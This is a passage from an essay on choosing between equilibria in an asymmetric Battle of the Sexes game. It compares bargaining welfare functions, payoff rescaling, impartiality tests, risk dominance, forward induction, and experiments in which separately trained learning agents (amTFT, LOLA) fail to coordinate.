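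The utilitarian function ignores all this, so its recommendation can be impossible to carry out. If player 2 got 1.5 from a mismatch, the function would still select Bach, where player 2 gets only 1 and would do better by refusing to agree. Kıbrıs suggests restricting the choice to agreements that neither player considers worse than disagreement. With that restriction, the highest available sum would be at (3, 1.5).

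### Does the asymmetry depend on the units?

Calling the game asymmetric depends on comparing player 1's payoff of 4 with player 2's payoff of 1, and it isn't obvious that this comparison is justified. In standard utility theory, a player's payoffs represent only that player's preferences, including preferences between gambles, so doubling all of them leaves every preference the same. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, sets each player's payoff from disagreement to zero and then treats the remaining choice of scale as arbitrary.

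If we double player 2's payoffs, we get this table:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

This game is symmetric, but neither player has a reason to act differently, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves best responses and Nash equilibria unchanged. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that among transformations that treat each player and each strategy separately, these are the only ones guaranteed to do this. The mixed equilibrium was already a sign of the hidden symmetry, since each player goes to its own favourite concert with probability 2/3 in both tables.

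Nash calls a bargaining problem symmetric if *some* choice of scales makes it so. The asymmetric game is symmetric by that definition, so we can find its solution without the disputed property of independence. Symmetry and Pareto-optimality require (3, 3) in the doubled table, and undoing the doubling gives (3, 1.5). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions both satisfy these requirements, so they had to give the same solution when the disagreement point was (0, 0).

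The answers from the other two functions depend on the scale. The next table shows how often the players should go to Bach when we multiply player 2's payoffs by different numbers. Both players again get nothing for a mismatch.

| Player 2's payoffs multiplied by | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | never | half the time |
| 2 | any share is equally good | half the time | half the time |
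| 3 | never | 80% of the time | half the time |

At the original scale, the utilitarian function favours player 1 and the egalitarian function favours player 2. Tripling player 2's payoffs reverses this. The payoffs become (4, 3) at Bach and (2, 6) at Stravinsky, so Stravinsky has the higher sum, while the egalitarian function sends the players mostly to Bach because player 1 now gets less than player 2 at Stravinsky. A company could therefore argue for the same concert on grounds of total welfare at one scale and equality at the other.

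If we double player 2's payoffs, the two functions no longer conflict. An equal division of the rounds is optimal under both, though under the utilitarian function every other division is equally good. More generally, John Harsanyi established in 1959 that every two-player bargaining problem with a smooth frontier can be rescaled so that the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash solutions coincide. Rachmilevitch relies on this result.

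*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that this sensitivity also lets players manipulate the utilitarian outcome just by rescaling the payoffs they declare. An obvious fix is to rescale each player's payoffs so that their best available payoff is 1, and then add the players' payoffs for each outcome. In the asymmetric game, Bach then scores 1 + 0.5 and Stravinsky scores 0.5 + 1, so they tie.

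Bargaining functions that ignore the scale of payoffs are harder to exploit, but they can still reward a player for misrepresenting its attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff that the candidate wants to keep high. Under the Nash function, the agreed tariff is 1/2 if both are risk-neutral but falls to 1/3 if the candidate appears risk-averse. A risk-averse candidate therefore gains by appearing risk-neutral.

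Rescaling does not remove every asymmetry. Suppose a mismatch pays nothing, meeting at Bach pays (a, b), and meeting at Stravinsky pays (c, e). To make the matches mirror images, we need a multiplier m for player 2's payoffs such that a = m × e and m × b = c. These equations give m = a/e and m = c/b, so both can hold only if a × b = c × e. In other words, the product of the two players' payoffs must be the same at both matches.

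The asymmetric game meets this condition because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. The same equality gave the two concerts the same Nash product in a single round. If player 1 got 5 at Bach instead of 4, the products would be 5 and 4, and no change of units would make the game symmetric. The extreme game, with products of 150 and 11, is much further from symmetry. The rescaling objection therefore applies to the particular numbers that Stastny and colleagues chose, and would not apply to most games with unequal payoffs.

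### When payoffs share a unit

The best reply to the objection is that payoffs are sometimes amounts of something, such as money. If the agents work for two companies and the table lists profits in millions of dollars, doubling player 2's payoffs means that its company earns twice as much. Rachmilevitch distinguishes these two views of bargaining. On the first, payoffs can't be compared between players, so only solutions that ignore scale, such as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, make sense. On the second, payoffs measure something like willingness to pay, so adding or equalising them is meaningful.

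People seem to treat money differently from other numbers. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Crawford (2013), describes experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in which pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. If the scale of each player's payoffs doesn't matter, the players should split the tickets equally whatever the prizes are.

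When the players knew only their own prizes, almost all of them split the tickets nearly equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the $5 prize got roughly 65 tickets on average, about halfway between an equal split and the 80 tickets that would have equalized expected winnings. The researchers then stated the prizes in chips, which each player could privately exchange for money. Players who knew each other's prizes in chips, but not what the chips were worth to the other player, went back to splitting the tickets nearly equally. So the players cared about inequality in money, but not about every inequality they could see.

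Having a common unit did not make agreement easier. Between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the experiment and on what the players knew. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they were unsure what the other knew. Players with the $20 prize understood what was at stake, and when only they knew both prizes, they usually kept their own prize secret and the tickets were mostly split evenly. Two companies may therefore not avoid conflict by disclosing their agents' payoffs in dollars, since the disclosure would also give each of them another principle to appeal to.

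Money has a second effect when the companies can pay each other. They could go to Bach every time for a total of 5 per round, and player 1 could pay 1.5 per round to player 2. Each would end up with 2.5, which is better for both than Stravinsky. When bargainers can trade in money and value it at a constant rate, Nash's solution is to choose the plan with the largest total and then make payments until the gains are equal. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions give the same payment. The utilitarian function also selects Bach, with or without the payment, since the payment leaves the total unchanged.

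The conflict in the asymmetric game therefore depends on payoffs that the players can compare but cannot easily transfer. Two charities that both count lives saved could be in this position, as could two companies whose agents can choose a joint plan but have no authority to make payments. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* models the cases between free transfers and no transfers by attaching a cost to each transfer.

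The objection also applies differently to learning agents than to people, because an agent's reward function is already a set of numbers whose scale its developers choose. Stastny and colleagues assume that each player fully knows the other's rewards, and they treat those rewards as comparable whenever they add them or compare their sizes. If one developer scored a successful deal as 1 and the other scored it as 100, the sum would mostly reflect that choice of scale. Such agents' rewards need a common meaning, such as dollars or hours saved, before it makes sense to call their payoffs unequal.

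### Other meanings of "asymmetric"

So far, "asymmetric" has described a game in which the players can attain some pair of payoffs but not its reverse. Many researchers use the word differently, which can make their results look more relevant to this problem than they are.

Some papers use "asymmetric" to mean only that the players prefer different outcomes. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that process images and text, includes a grid game in which a red and a blue player earn 2 and 1 points respectively if they meet on a red block, and 1 and 2 if they meet on a blue one. The paper calls these two equilibria "payoff-asymmetric", but the game as a whole is symmetric, like the classroom games with payments of $5 and $6.

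Others call a game asymmetric when the players have different roles, information or power. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used only symmetric games in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models. They argue that asymmetric games, such as one between a regulator and a firm, mix the strategic problem with differences between the players. But their choice also removes most of the conflict between fairness principles. They score outcomes with utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions, and report that all three give the same best outcomes in every scenario outside the game of Chicken. Their Battle of the Sexes scenarios can therefore show whether models coordinate, but not what happens when one model follows the utilitarian function and another the egalitarian one.

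Players can have unequal power even when their payoffs are symmetric. Theorists represent this by giving the more powerful player's gain a larger exponent in the Nash product. If player 1 has 60 per cent of the power in the symmetric game, the weighted product is highest at (3, 2), so the players go to Bach every time. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), which develops a weighted version of the rescaled utilitarian function, also notes that differences in power can lead to unequal outcomes in otherwise symmetric situations.

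In the asymmetric game, the same 60 per cent gives payoffs of (3.6, 1.2), and player 1 needs two thirds of the power to get Bach every time. But such a weighted function is not impartial. An agent that uses it to demand Bach is appealing to its own power, whereas a utilitarian agent can base the same demand on a principle that would sometimes favour the other player.

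## Reasonable and unreasonable equilibria

In the asymmetric game, a reasonable person could argue for either concert. Stastny and colleagues also describe a more lopsided game, in which they think only one of the two is defensible. They give just the payoffs for the two matches, so the zeros in this table are an assumption carried over from their other games:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
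|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 15, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 11 |

In the extreme game, both matches are Nash equilibria, because a player who abandons either one gets nothing. Both are also Pareto-optimal, since player 2 gets 11 at Stravinsky and only 10 at Bach. But if the players move from Bach to Stravinsky, player 2 gains one point and player 1 loses 14. Bach comes out ahead on all four of the scores used earlier for the symmetric game:

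| Score | Bach (15, 10) | Stravinsky (1, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 25 | 12 |
| Smaller payoff | 10 | 1 |
| Product of the payoffs | 150 | 11 |
| Larger payoff | 15 | 11 |

Stastny and colleagues call a Pareto-optimal equilibrium *reasonable* if some acceptable impartial welfare function would choose it. They call the Stravinsky equilibrium unreasonable and claim that no impartial welfare function would prefer it. That claim is false if we allow every impartial function rather than only the acceptable ones.

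### Why impartiality favours Bach

Swapping the players' payoffs does not change an impartial function's score, so (1, 11) and (11, 1) score the same. Both players get more at (15, 10) than at (11, 1). So any impartial function whose score rises whenever both payoffs rise, as most do, ranks (15, 10) above (11, 1), and therefore above (1, 11).

The paper never states the premise that welfare rises when both payoffs rise. It requires only that the function be impartial and that its highest-scoring outcome be Pareto-optimal. In this game, a perverse rule that scores each outcome by the gap between the two payoffs meets both requirements. The rule is impartial, and Stravinsky, which scores highest because its gap is 10 rather than 5, is Pareto-optimal.

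Stastny and colleagues could reply that a welfare function must pick a Pareto-optimal outcome in every game, which would supply the missing premise. In a game whose only outcomes were (15, 10) and (11, 1), only (15, 10) would be Pareto-optimal, so the function would have to score it higher. The gap rule would fail this requirement because it would pick (11, 1).

In the theory of justice, this type of argument is called the *Suppes-Sen principle*. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a version of it in 1966, and the economist Amartya Sen revised it in 1970. Under the principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone would gain from the change after some reshuffling of who gets which payoff. Sen thought it captured the most appealing common ground between utilitarians and people who put the worst-off first. *Fair Bargains* (Mariotti, 1999) applied the principle to bargaining theory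 and described it as a weak criterion of impartiality.

Under the principle, one outcome of a two-player game beats another if its larger payoff is higher than the other's larger payoff and its smaller payoff is higher than the other's smaller payoff. Bach wins in the extreme game because 15 is more than 11 and 10 is more than 1.

When payoffs are positive, this test rules out exactly the equilibria it should. If no available outcome beats an equilibrium on both the larger and the smaller payoff, some impartial function gives that equilibrium the top score. One such function divides an outcome's larger payoff by the equilibrium's larger payoff, does the same with the smaller payoffs, and takes the lower ratio. The equilibrium scores 1, and only an outcome that beat it on both payoffs could score more. This function is impartial and rises when both payoffs rise, though it may look contrived.

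In the asymmetric game, both concerts pass the test because moving from Stravinsky to Bach raises the larger payoff from 2 to 4 but lowers the smaller one from 2 to 1. Every mixture of the two also passes, since each extra round at Bach raises the larger average payoff and lowers the smaller one. The test therefore does not help settle the conflict between the utilitarian and egalitarian functions in that game.

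One objection is that no combination of choices in the extreme game gives (11, 1), even with a coin toss, so it seems odd to reject a possible outcome by comparing it with an impossible one. Mariotti considers this objection and shows that his main result still holds if the principle applies only when the swapped payoffs are attainable. But that weaker version would not rule out Stravinsky in the extreme game. I think the better answer is that (11, 1) is the same distribution with the players' positions exchanged. Anyone who agrees that it doesn't matter which player gets the 11 has already accepted the comparison.

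### Plans that mix the concerts

If the players meet repeatedly, we can apply the test to their whole plan. Suppose they spend a fraction t of their rounds at Bach and the rest at Stravinsky. Player 1 averages 1 + 14t and player 2 averages 11 − t. Both average about 10.33 when t = 2/3.

A plan is unreasonable if the players spend less than two thirds of their rounds at Bach, because another plan then raises both the maximum and the minimum of the two players' payoffs. For example, splitting the rounds equally gives (8, 10.5), while going to Bach seven times in ten gives (10.8, 10.3). Once the players spend at least two thirds of their rounds at Bach, no other plan raises both the maximum and the minimum.

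So agents can still disagree about how to play the extreme game. The egalitarian function selects Bach exactly two thirds of the time, the Kalai-Smorodinsky function about 91 per cent of the time, and the utilitarian and Nash functions every time. A single visit to Stravinsky is therefore weak evidence that an agent is being unreasonable, because the agents could be splitting payoffs equally by going to Stravinsky every third round.

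The Kalai-Smorodinsky function passes here but not in every game. In an example from Mariotti, with the payoffs multiplied by eight to give whole numbers, the players can mix agreements worth (0, 8), (5, 8) and (9, 0), and get nothing if they disagree. The function picks roughly (6.2, 5.5), although (5.8, 6.4) is available and gives more to both the better-off player and the worse-off player, whichever player that is. Stastny and colleagues list this function among the standard ones, so by their own argument a function on that list may still choose an unreasonable outcome.

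### Changing the units

The test compares one player's payoff with the other's, so its result can change with the units. Suppose we double player 2's payoffs, as we did in the asymmetric game. The payoffs are then (15, 20) for Bach and (1, 22) for Stravinsky. A rule that scores each equilibrium by its larger payoff now ranks Stravinsky higher, because 22 is more than 20, so Stravinsky passes the test.

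The other rules are less sensitive. This table shows how far we can rescale player 2's payoffs before each rule stops preferring Bach, if the players must choose one concert or the other:

| Rule | Prefers Bach when player 2's multiplier is |
|---|---|
| Larger payoff | below 15/11, or about 1.36 |
| Utilitarian | below 14 |
| Egalitarian | above 1/10 |
| Nash | any positive number |

The utilitarian limit is where 15 + 10m equals 1 + 11m, with m as the multiplier. The egalitarian limit is where player 2's payoff at Bach falls to 1, which is player 1's payoff at Stravinsky. The Nash product is 150m at Bach and 11m at Stravinsky, so Bach's is larger for any positive multiplier. Stravinsky fails the test only when the multiplier is between 1/10 and 15/11, where all four rules prefer Bach.

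That range is narrow, and its upper limit comes from the larger-payoff rule, which hardly anyone would defend. We can exclude that rule by adding the premise that evening out the payoffs, without changing their total, never makes an outcome worse. When player 2's payoffs are doubled, (1, 22) is then no better than (11.5, 11.5), which is worse for both players than (15, 20). With this premise, Stravinsky is unreasonable for any multiplier between 1/10 and 14. Outside that range, a sincere utilitarian or egalitarian would choose it.

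If nobody knows the right scale, a more demanding approach is to look for a choice that would pass at every scale. Mariotti imagines an arbitrator who believes in the Suppes-Sen principle but cannot tell how one player's payoffs compare with the other's. If the choice must never violate the principle or depend on the units, the arbitrator has to follow the Nash function. Mariotti proves this both for players who can mix agreements and for players with only a finite list to choose from. Anbarci later showed that a weaker version of the principle is enough.

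This approach rules out much more than the original test. Suppose player 1's payoff at Bach in the asymmetric game were 5 instead of 4. Bach would give (5, 1) and Stravinsky (2, 2), and both would pass the original test. But multiplying player 2's payoffs by 2.25 gives (5, 2.25) and (2, 4.5), so Bach has both the larger high payoff and the larger low payoff. Mariotti's arbitrator would have to reject Stravinsky, even though an egalitarian who trusted the original units would have a good reason to choose it. With the actual payoff of 4, the Nash products are equal, so neither concert beats the other at any scale.

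The test is most useful to two companies when they already agree on a common unit, such as money. It can then rule out the least defensible equilibria without requiring a choice between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. If they don't agree on a unit, they can either accept that they may learn very little from the test or adopt something close to the Nash function, which one of them may have rejected for other reasons.

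Mariotti also limits his argument to cases where fairness depends only on the payoffs. If player 1 had promised to go to Stravinsky in return for an earlier favour, (1, 11) might be fair even though it fails the test.

### How players can end up there anyway

Calling the Stravinsky equilibrium unreasonable does not make it less stable, since player 1 still gets nothing by leaving it alone.

The same is true in the repeated game. Stastny and colleagues define a *norm* as a prescribed way of playing, a rule for detecting departures from it, and a response to them. In one of their examples for the repeated asymmetric game, both players always go to Bach, even if the other deviates. Always going to Stravinsky would work just as well as a norm in the extreme game, because neither player could gain by deviating alone and the definition does not require a norm to be fair.

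However, player 1 should go to Stravinsky only if it is more than about 94 per cent sure that player 2 will be there. If it puts that probability at b, its expected payoff is b from Stravinsky and 15(1 − b) from Bach, so Stravinsky is better only when b is above 15/16. Player 2 should go to Stravinsky if it is more than about 48 per cent sure that player 1 will be there.

As in Luce and Raiffa's story, player 2 can remove player 1's doubt by committing to Stravinsky first. Player 1 then follows and gets one point. Player 1 can likewise commit to Bach first, and it has far more to gain by doing so.

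Suppose each player must decide whether to commit to its favourite without knowing whether the other has already done so. Player 2 can settle for 10 at Bach. If it commits to Stravinsky instead, it gets 11 if player 1 is still free to follow and nothing if player 1 has committed to Bach. Committing is better only if the chance that player 1 has already committed is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Player 1 can settle for 1 at Stravinsky or commit to Bach and get 15 if player 2 is still free to follow, so it should commit unless the chance that player 2 has already committed is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent.

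So a player 2 that understands the payoffs should rarely take the risk. It might still take it if it could see that player 1 had not committed yet, or if its developer had trained it to hold out for the best deal in every negotiation. In the asymmetric game, the same calculation gives both players a limit of exactly 50 per cent, so neither has a stronger reason to back down.

Committing first need not decide the outcome if the other player can prepare for it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an essay about binding commitments between advanced AI systems, points out that such systems could make their demands conditional on each other's decision procedures. In the extreme game, player 1 could commit in advance to accepting any proposal that passes the reasonableness test and refusing any that fails. If player 2 learned of this in time, it would get nothing by committing to Stravinsky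 and 10 by going to Bach.

Player 1 loses only one point by carrying out its threat to refuse Stravinsky. But the threat works only if player 2 learns of it before committing and both players apply the test in the same units. The essay suggests that developers could make an early commitment of this general kind by writing strong norms of impartiality into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and that outsiders could audit.

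An agent could also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so the other gains nothing by committing early. According to the essay, this is risky because both agents may try it. The essay does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and if they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it had planned to do without a deal.

### Risk dominance

Game theorists have also proposed ways of choosing an equilibrium that don't appeal to fairness. One is *risk dominance*, from a theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. For each equilibrium, we calculate how much each player would lose by deviating alone, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. It is, roughly, the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

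In the extreme game, the products are 15 × 10 = 150 for Bach and 1 × 11 = 11 for Stravinsky, so Bach is risk-dominant. In the asymmetric game, they are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

These equal the Nash products only because every mismatch gives both players zero. Suppose player 2 likes Stravinsky enough to get 9.5 from going there alone while player 1 is at Bach. Player 2 would then lose only 0.5 by switching from the Bach match to Stravinsky, and the product for Bach would fall to 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. The product for Stravinsky would still be 11, so Stravinsky would become risk-dominant.

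The matches would still pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), so Stravinsky would remain unreasonable on Stastny and colleagues' test. Mariotti, however, compares gains over disagreement. If disagreement means that each player goes to its own favourite, the gains are now (15, 0.5) at Bach and (1, 1.5) at Stravinsky, so Stravinsky passes his test. Player 2 can now say that it gives up a great deal by agreeing to Bach. Since the paper never specifies what a mismatch pays in the extreme game, its verdict depends on the assumption that disagreement is bad for both players.

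### Forward induction

*Forward induction* is a way of reading a player's intentions from what it has already given up. Suppose that before the extreme game begins, player 2 can choose between playing it and taking a sure payoff of 10.5. If player 2 decides to play, player 1 can reason as follows:

1. Player 2 would get at most 10 by playing and going to Bach, so it would have done better to take the 10.5.
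2. It must therefore be planning to go to Stravinsky, where it could get 11.
3. Player 1 should go there too, since 1 is better than 0.

If player 2 expects player 1 to reason this way, player 2 should turn down the 10.5 and go to Stravinsky. Forward induction therefore selects the unreasonable equilibrium. If player 1 instead has an outside option worth 2, the same reasoning selects Bach, because player 1 would not give up 2 to get 1 at Stravinsky. The result depends on who holds the option and how much it is worth.

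Acting on this argument also takes a lot of confidence. Player 2 would be risking 10.5 points to gain half a point, so it should play only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that player 1 will follow.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, tested forward induction on a symmetric game in which either way of coordinating paid one player 600 and the other 200. In the basic version, one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect came from offering the option to just one player, which created a focal point by distinguishing the two players. An option worth less than 200 could also have that effect, although turning it down would reveal nothing about a player's plans.

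Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report on 154 students in Bonn who played a game in 1989 and 1990 whose two matches paid (9, 3) and (6, 6), with nothing for a mismatch. Both matches pass the reasonableness test, since (9, 3) has the larger maximum and (6, 6) the larger minimum. The students nevertheless reached (6, 6) in 86 per cent of plays and (9, 3) in only 1 per cent.

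In about half of the plays, player 1 could first take an outside option that paid (7, 4). Turning down 7 makes sense only for a player who hopes for 9, so forward induction predicts that the players will reach (9, 3). They reached it in less than 2 per cent of these plays, and player 1 took the outside option in 88 per cent.

Staying out was sensible, given how the students in player 2's position behaved. Player 1 needed at least a 7/9 chance, or about 78 per cent, of getting the 9 to make entering worthwhile. When player 1 did enter, player 2 accepted the unequal split only 18 per cent of the time, and almost half of the plays ended in a mismatch.

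Balkenborg and Nagel think that fairness mattered, partly because forward induction had predicted play well in an earlier experiment with a symmetric game that had no equal split. If more than two ninths of the people in player 2's position would rather get nothing than accept 3 while player 1 gets 9, a player 1 who cares only about its own payoff does better by taking the option. But (6, 6) is also risk-dominant, with a product of 36 against 27 for (9, 3), so the experiment cannot fully separate a preference for equality from caution.

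## When separately trained agents follow different principles

Two agents can both reject unreasonable equilibria and still fail to agree. In the asymmetric game, for example, a utilitarian agent from one company always goes to Bach and an egalitarian agent from another always goes to Stravinsky, so they never meet and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, in which principals have separately trained their agents to follow welfare functions that select incompatible equilibria.

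This can happen even if neither company is selfish. If player 1's agent is utilitarian and player 2's is egalitarian, each goes to its own company's favourite concert, which could look like stubbornness. If we swap the principles, player 1's agent goes to Stravinsky and player 2's goes to Bach. Each agent then chooses the concert its own company likes less, and the payoffs are still (0, 0).

A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates ideas from game theory into machine learning terms, describes the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions as a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser. The same is true here, since both agents can be perfectly optimised and still fail to coordinate.

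Stastny and colleagues add that games can involve different degrees of normative disagreement, and suggest as an example measure the difference between the highest utilitarian score and the highest egalitarian score. In the asymmetric game this is 5 − 2 = 3. But it is a poor measure, because it is 2 − 1 = 1 in pure coordination, where the two functions recommend the same outcomes. A more informative measure would be how much the agents lose when they follow different functions, which in the asymmetric game is their entire payoff.

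### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers can miss this problem if they test agents only in *self-play*, where agents that trained together play each other, and not in *cross-play*, where the agents come from separate training runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that agents that learn together often settle on arbitrary conventions that nobody else knows.

Zero-shot coordination is the study of how agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. In its standard set-up, developers can agree on a learning rule in advance but must then train their agents independently. Some researchers also test harder pairings. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. Stastny and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that share a welfare function from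 agents that don't. The companies they describe are worse off than the developers in the standard set-up, who all want the same outcome and have at least agreed on how to train for it.

### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did last. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended the idea to games in which no single action is labelled "defect". Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

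1. Before deployment, the developer uses self-play to train a cooperative policy, which maximises the players' total payoff, and a selfish policy to use as punishment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner acts, the agent estimates how much more the partner gains than it would have gained from the cooperative action, and adds the difference to a running balance.
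3. If the balance passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishment policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent then goes back to cooperating.

In a grid game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these agents scored 63 points each on average, compared with 2 points for agents trained selfishly. Lerer and Peysakhovich thought maximising the total score was a natural definition of cooperation in symmetric games like this one. They warned that players would also face a coordination problem if there were several ways to divide the gains from cooperation, and left that problem for later work.

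Stastny and colleagues adapted the method so that the cooperative policy can maximise any chosen welfare function. They also made the punishment policy minimise the partner's payoff. They used immediate rewards to estimate the partner's gain from defecting, because long simulations were so noisy that agents detected defections that hadn't happened.

The agents were trained on two welfare functions, one utilitarian and one *inequity-averse*. The inequity-averse function is the total payoff minus a penalty of β times the gap between the players' recent payoffs. If we ignore the averaging over recent rounds, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky scores higher when β is above 1/3.

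With a large enough β, this function agrees with the egalitarian one in the asymmetric game, but the two functions are different. In a single round of the extreme game, an agent with β above 5 would prefer a mismatch, worth (0, 0), to Bach, worth (15, 10), because it would give the 5-point gap more weight than the 25-point total. This preference would violate Pareto-optimality. In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues say they chose these two functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them.

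The draft reports average payoffs from 40 training runs on the repeated asymmetric game, with 100 rounds per episode and a discount factor of 0.96:

| How the two agents trained | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together, utilitarian | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Together, inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Separately, both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Separately, both inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Separately, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

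Agents that shared a welfare function did almost as well with separately trained agents as with their training partners. Pairs with different welfare functions got nothing, no matter which player followed which.

The tit-for-tat mechanism didn't help because it detects only partners who gain by departing from the plan. Suppose the utilitarian agent is player 1. It expects player 2 to go to Bach and get 1. Player 2 goes to Stravinsky instead and gets 0, so the utilitarian agent records a gain of −1. The other agent expects player 1 at Stravinsky and records a gain of −2. Neither agent's running total ever reaches the threshold, so both carry on. Punishment would have been useless anyway, because the worst either player can do to the other in this game is go to a different concert, which they were both already doing.

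The zeros in the last row follow from the payoff table, since two agents get nothing if one has learned to go only to Bach and the other only to Stravinsky. The more informative result is in the rows above, where a shared welfare function was enough for separately trained agents to coordinate.

Even that result depends partly on which agents the researchers kept. They report in the published paper that utilitarian training on this game sometimes produced agents that went to Stravinsky together, and that they discarded these agents. Two agents that both want to maximise the total can get stuck in this mistake, because if only one of them switches to Bach, the total falls from 4 to 0.

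The researchers don't say how many runs they discarded. If it was one in ten, then with those runs included, two separately trained utilitarian agents would have matched only about 82 per cent of the time, and a utilitarian agent would have matched an inequity-averse one about 10 per cent of the time. So discarding them made a shared principle look more reliable and a difference in principle look more damaging. The draft doesn't mention discarding any runs, but its self-play average of 3.97 is too high to include even one stray run in 40, which would have lowered it to 3.95 or less.

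There is a reasonable case for discarding them, since an agent that failed to learn its principle can't show what happens when principles conflict. But a company might not notice the failure if it only checked that its agent coordinated with its training partner, because an agent stuck at Stravinsky would pass that check.

The utilitarian and egalitarian welfare functions also happen to be maximized at opposite ends of the range of possible agreements. An agent following the Nash function would want to split its time equally between the concerts, for example by alternating. Against a utilitarian agent that always goes to Bach, it would match every other round, for average payoffs of about (2, 0.5). Against an egalitarian agent, the average payoffs would be about (1, 1). Both are bad outcomes, but better than (0, 0). Two Nash agents could still alternate out of step, so sharing a welfare function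 isn't always enough for agents to coordinate.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The other training method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed that most learning agents treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, even though it is learning too. LOLA trains an agent to influence what the other agent learns.

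Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each agent's policy, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ a little in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest. That direction is called the gradient, written ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent does the following instead:

1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step, assuming that the other agent is an ordinary learner. The predicted step is η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the step.
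2. It estimates its own payoff after that step, which is approximately V₁ plus the predicted step times ∇₂V₁, the effect of θ₂ on its payoff.
3. It works out how changing θ₁ would change the predicted step, and moves in the direction that improves its estimated payoff.

The resulting update, with δ as the size of the agent's own step, is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first added term is ordinary learning. The second is meant to shape player 2. It multiplies how much player 2's policy affects player 1's payoff by how much player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns.

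A single round of the asymmetric game shows the effect this extra term can have. Let p and q be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 go to Bach, and suppose each agent adjusts its own probability directly. Then V₁ = 6pq − 2p − 2q + 2 and V₂ = 3pq − 2p − 2q + 2. If both probabilities start at 1/2, ordinary learning raises p at a rate of 1 and lowers q at a rate of 0.5. With η = 0.5, LOLA raises p at a rate of 2.5 and lowers q at a rate of 2. Both agents move faster toward the concert they prefer, because each predicts that this will teach the other to give in.

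Two LOLA learners can also get stuck. Suppose player 1 is certain to go to Bach and player 2 is certain to go to Stravinsky. Ordinary learners would both start to shift toward the other's choice. But player 1's LOLA update is −2 + 12η, and player 2's is 1 − 12η. When η is above 1/6, player 1's update is positive and player 2's is negative, so neither moves.

*COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction to LOLA, calls this kind of behaviour "arrogant". LOLA agents assume that they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves, which is false if the opponent also uses LOLA. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) tested LOLA in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. LOLA did well against an ordinary learner, with a payoff of 0.94, but got −85.96 against another LOLA agent because both kept driving straight.

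Stastny and colleagues applied LOLA to the repeated asymmetric game, again with 40 training runs and a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent's choice could depend only on what both players had done in the previous round, so a pair had only three efficient patterns available: always going to Bach, always going to Stravinsky, and alternating.

We can estimate how often the agents met at each concert from the average payoffs in the draft, because every match pays either (4, 1) or (2, 2). For example, the average payoffs in cross-play were 1.30 and 0.70. If the agents spent a share x of their rounds together at Bach and a share y together at Stravinsky, then 4x + 2y = 1.30 and x + 2y = 0.70, so x = 0.20 and y = 0.25.

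| | Average payoffs | Both at Bach | Both at Stravinsky | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69, 1.34 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30, 0.70 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1.33, 0.67 | 22% | 22% | 56% |

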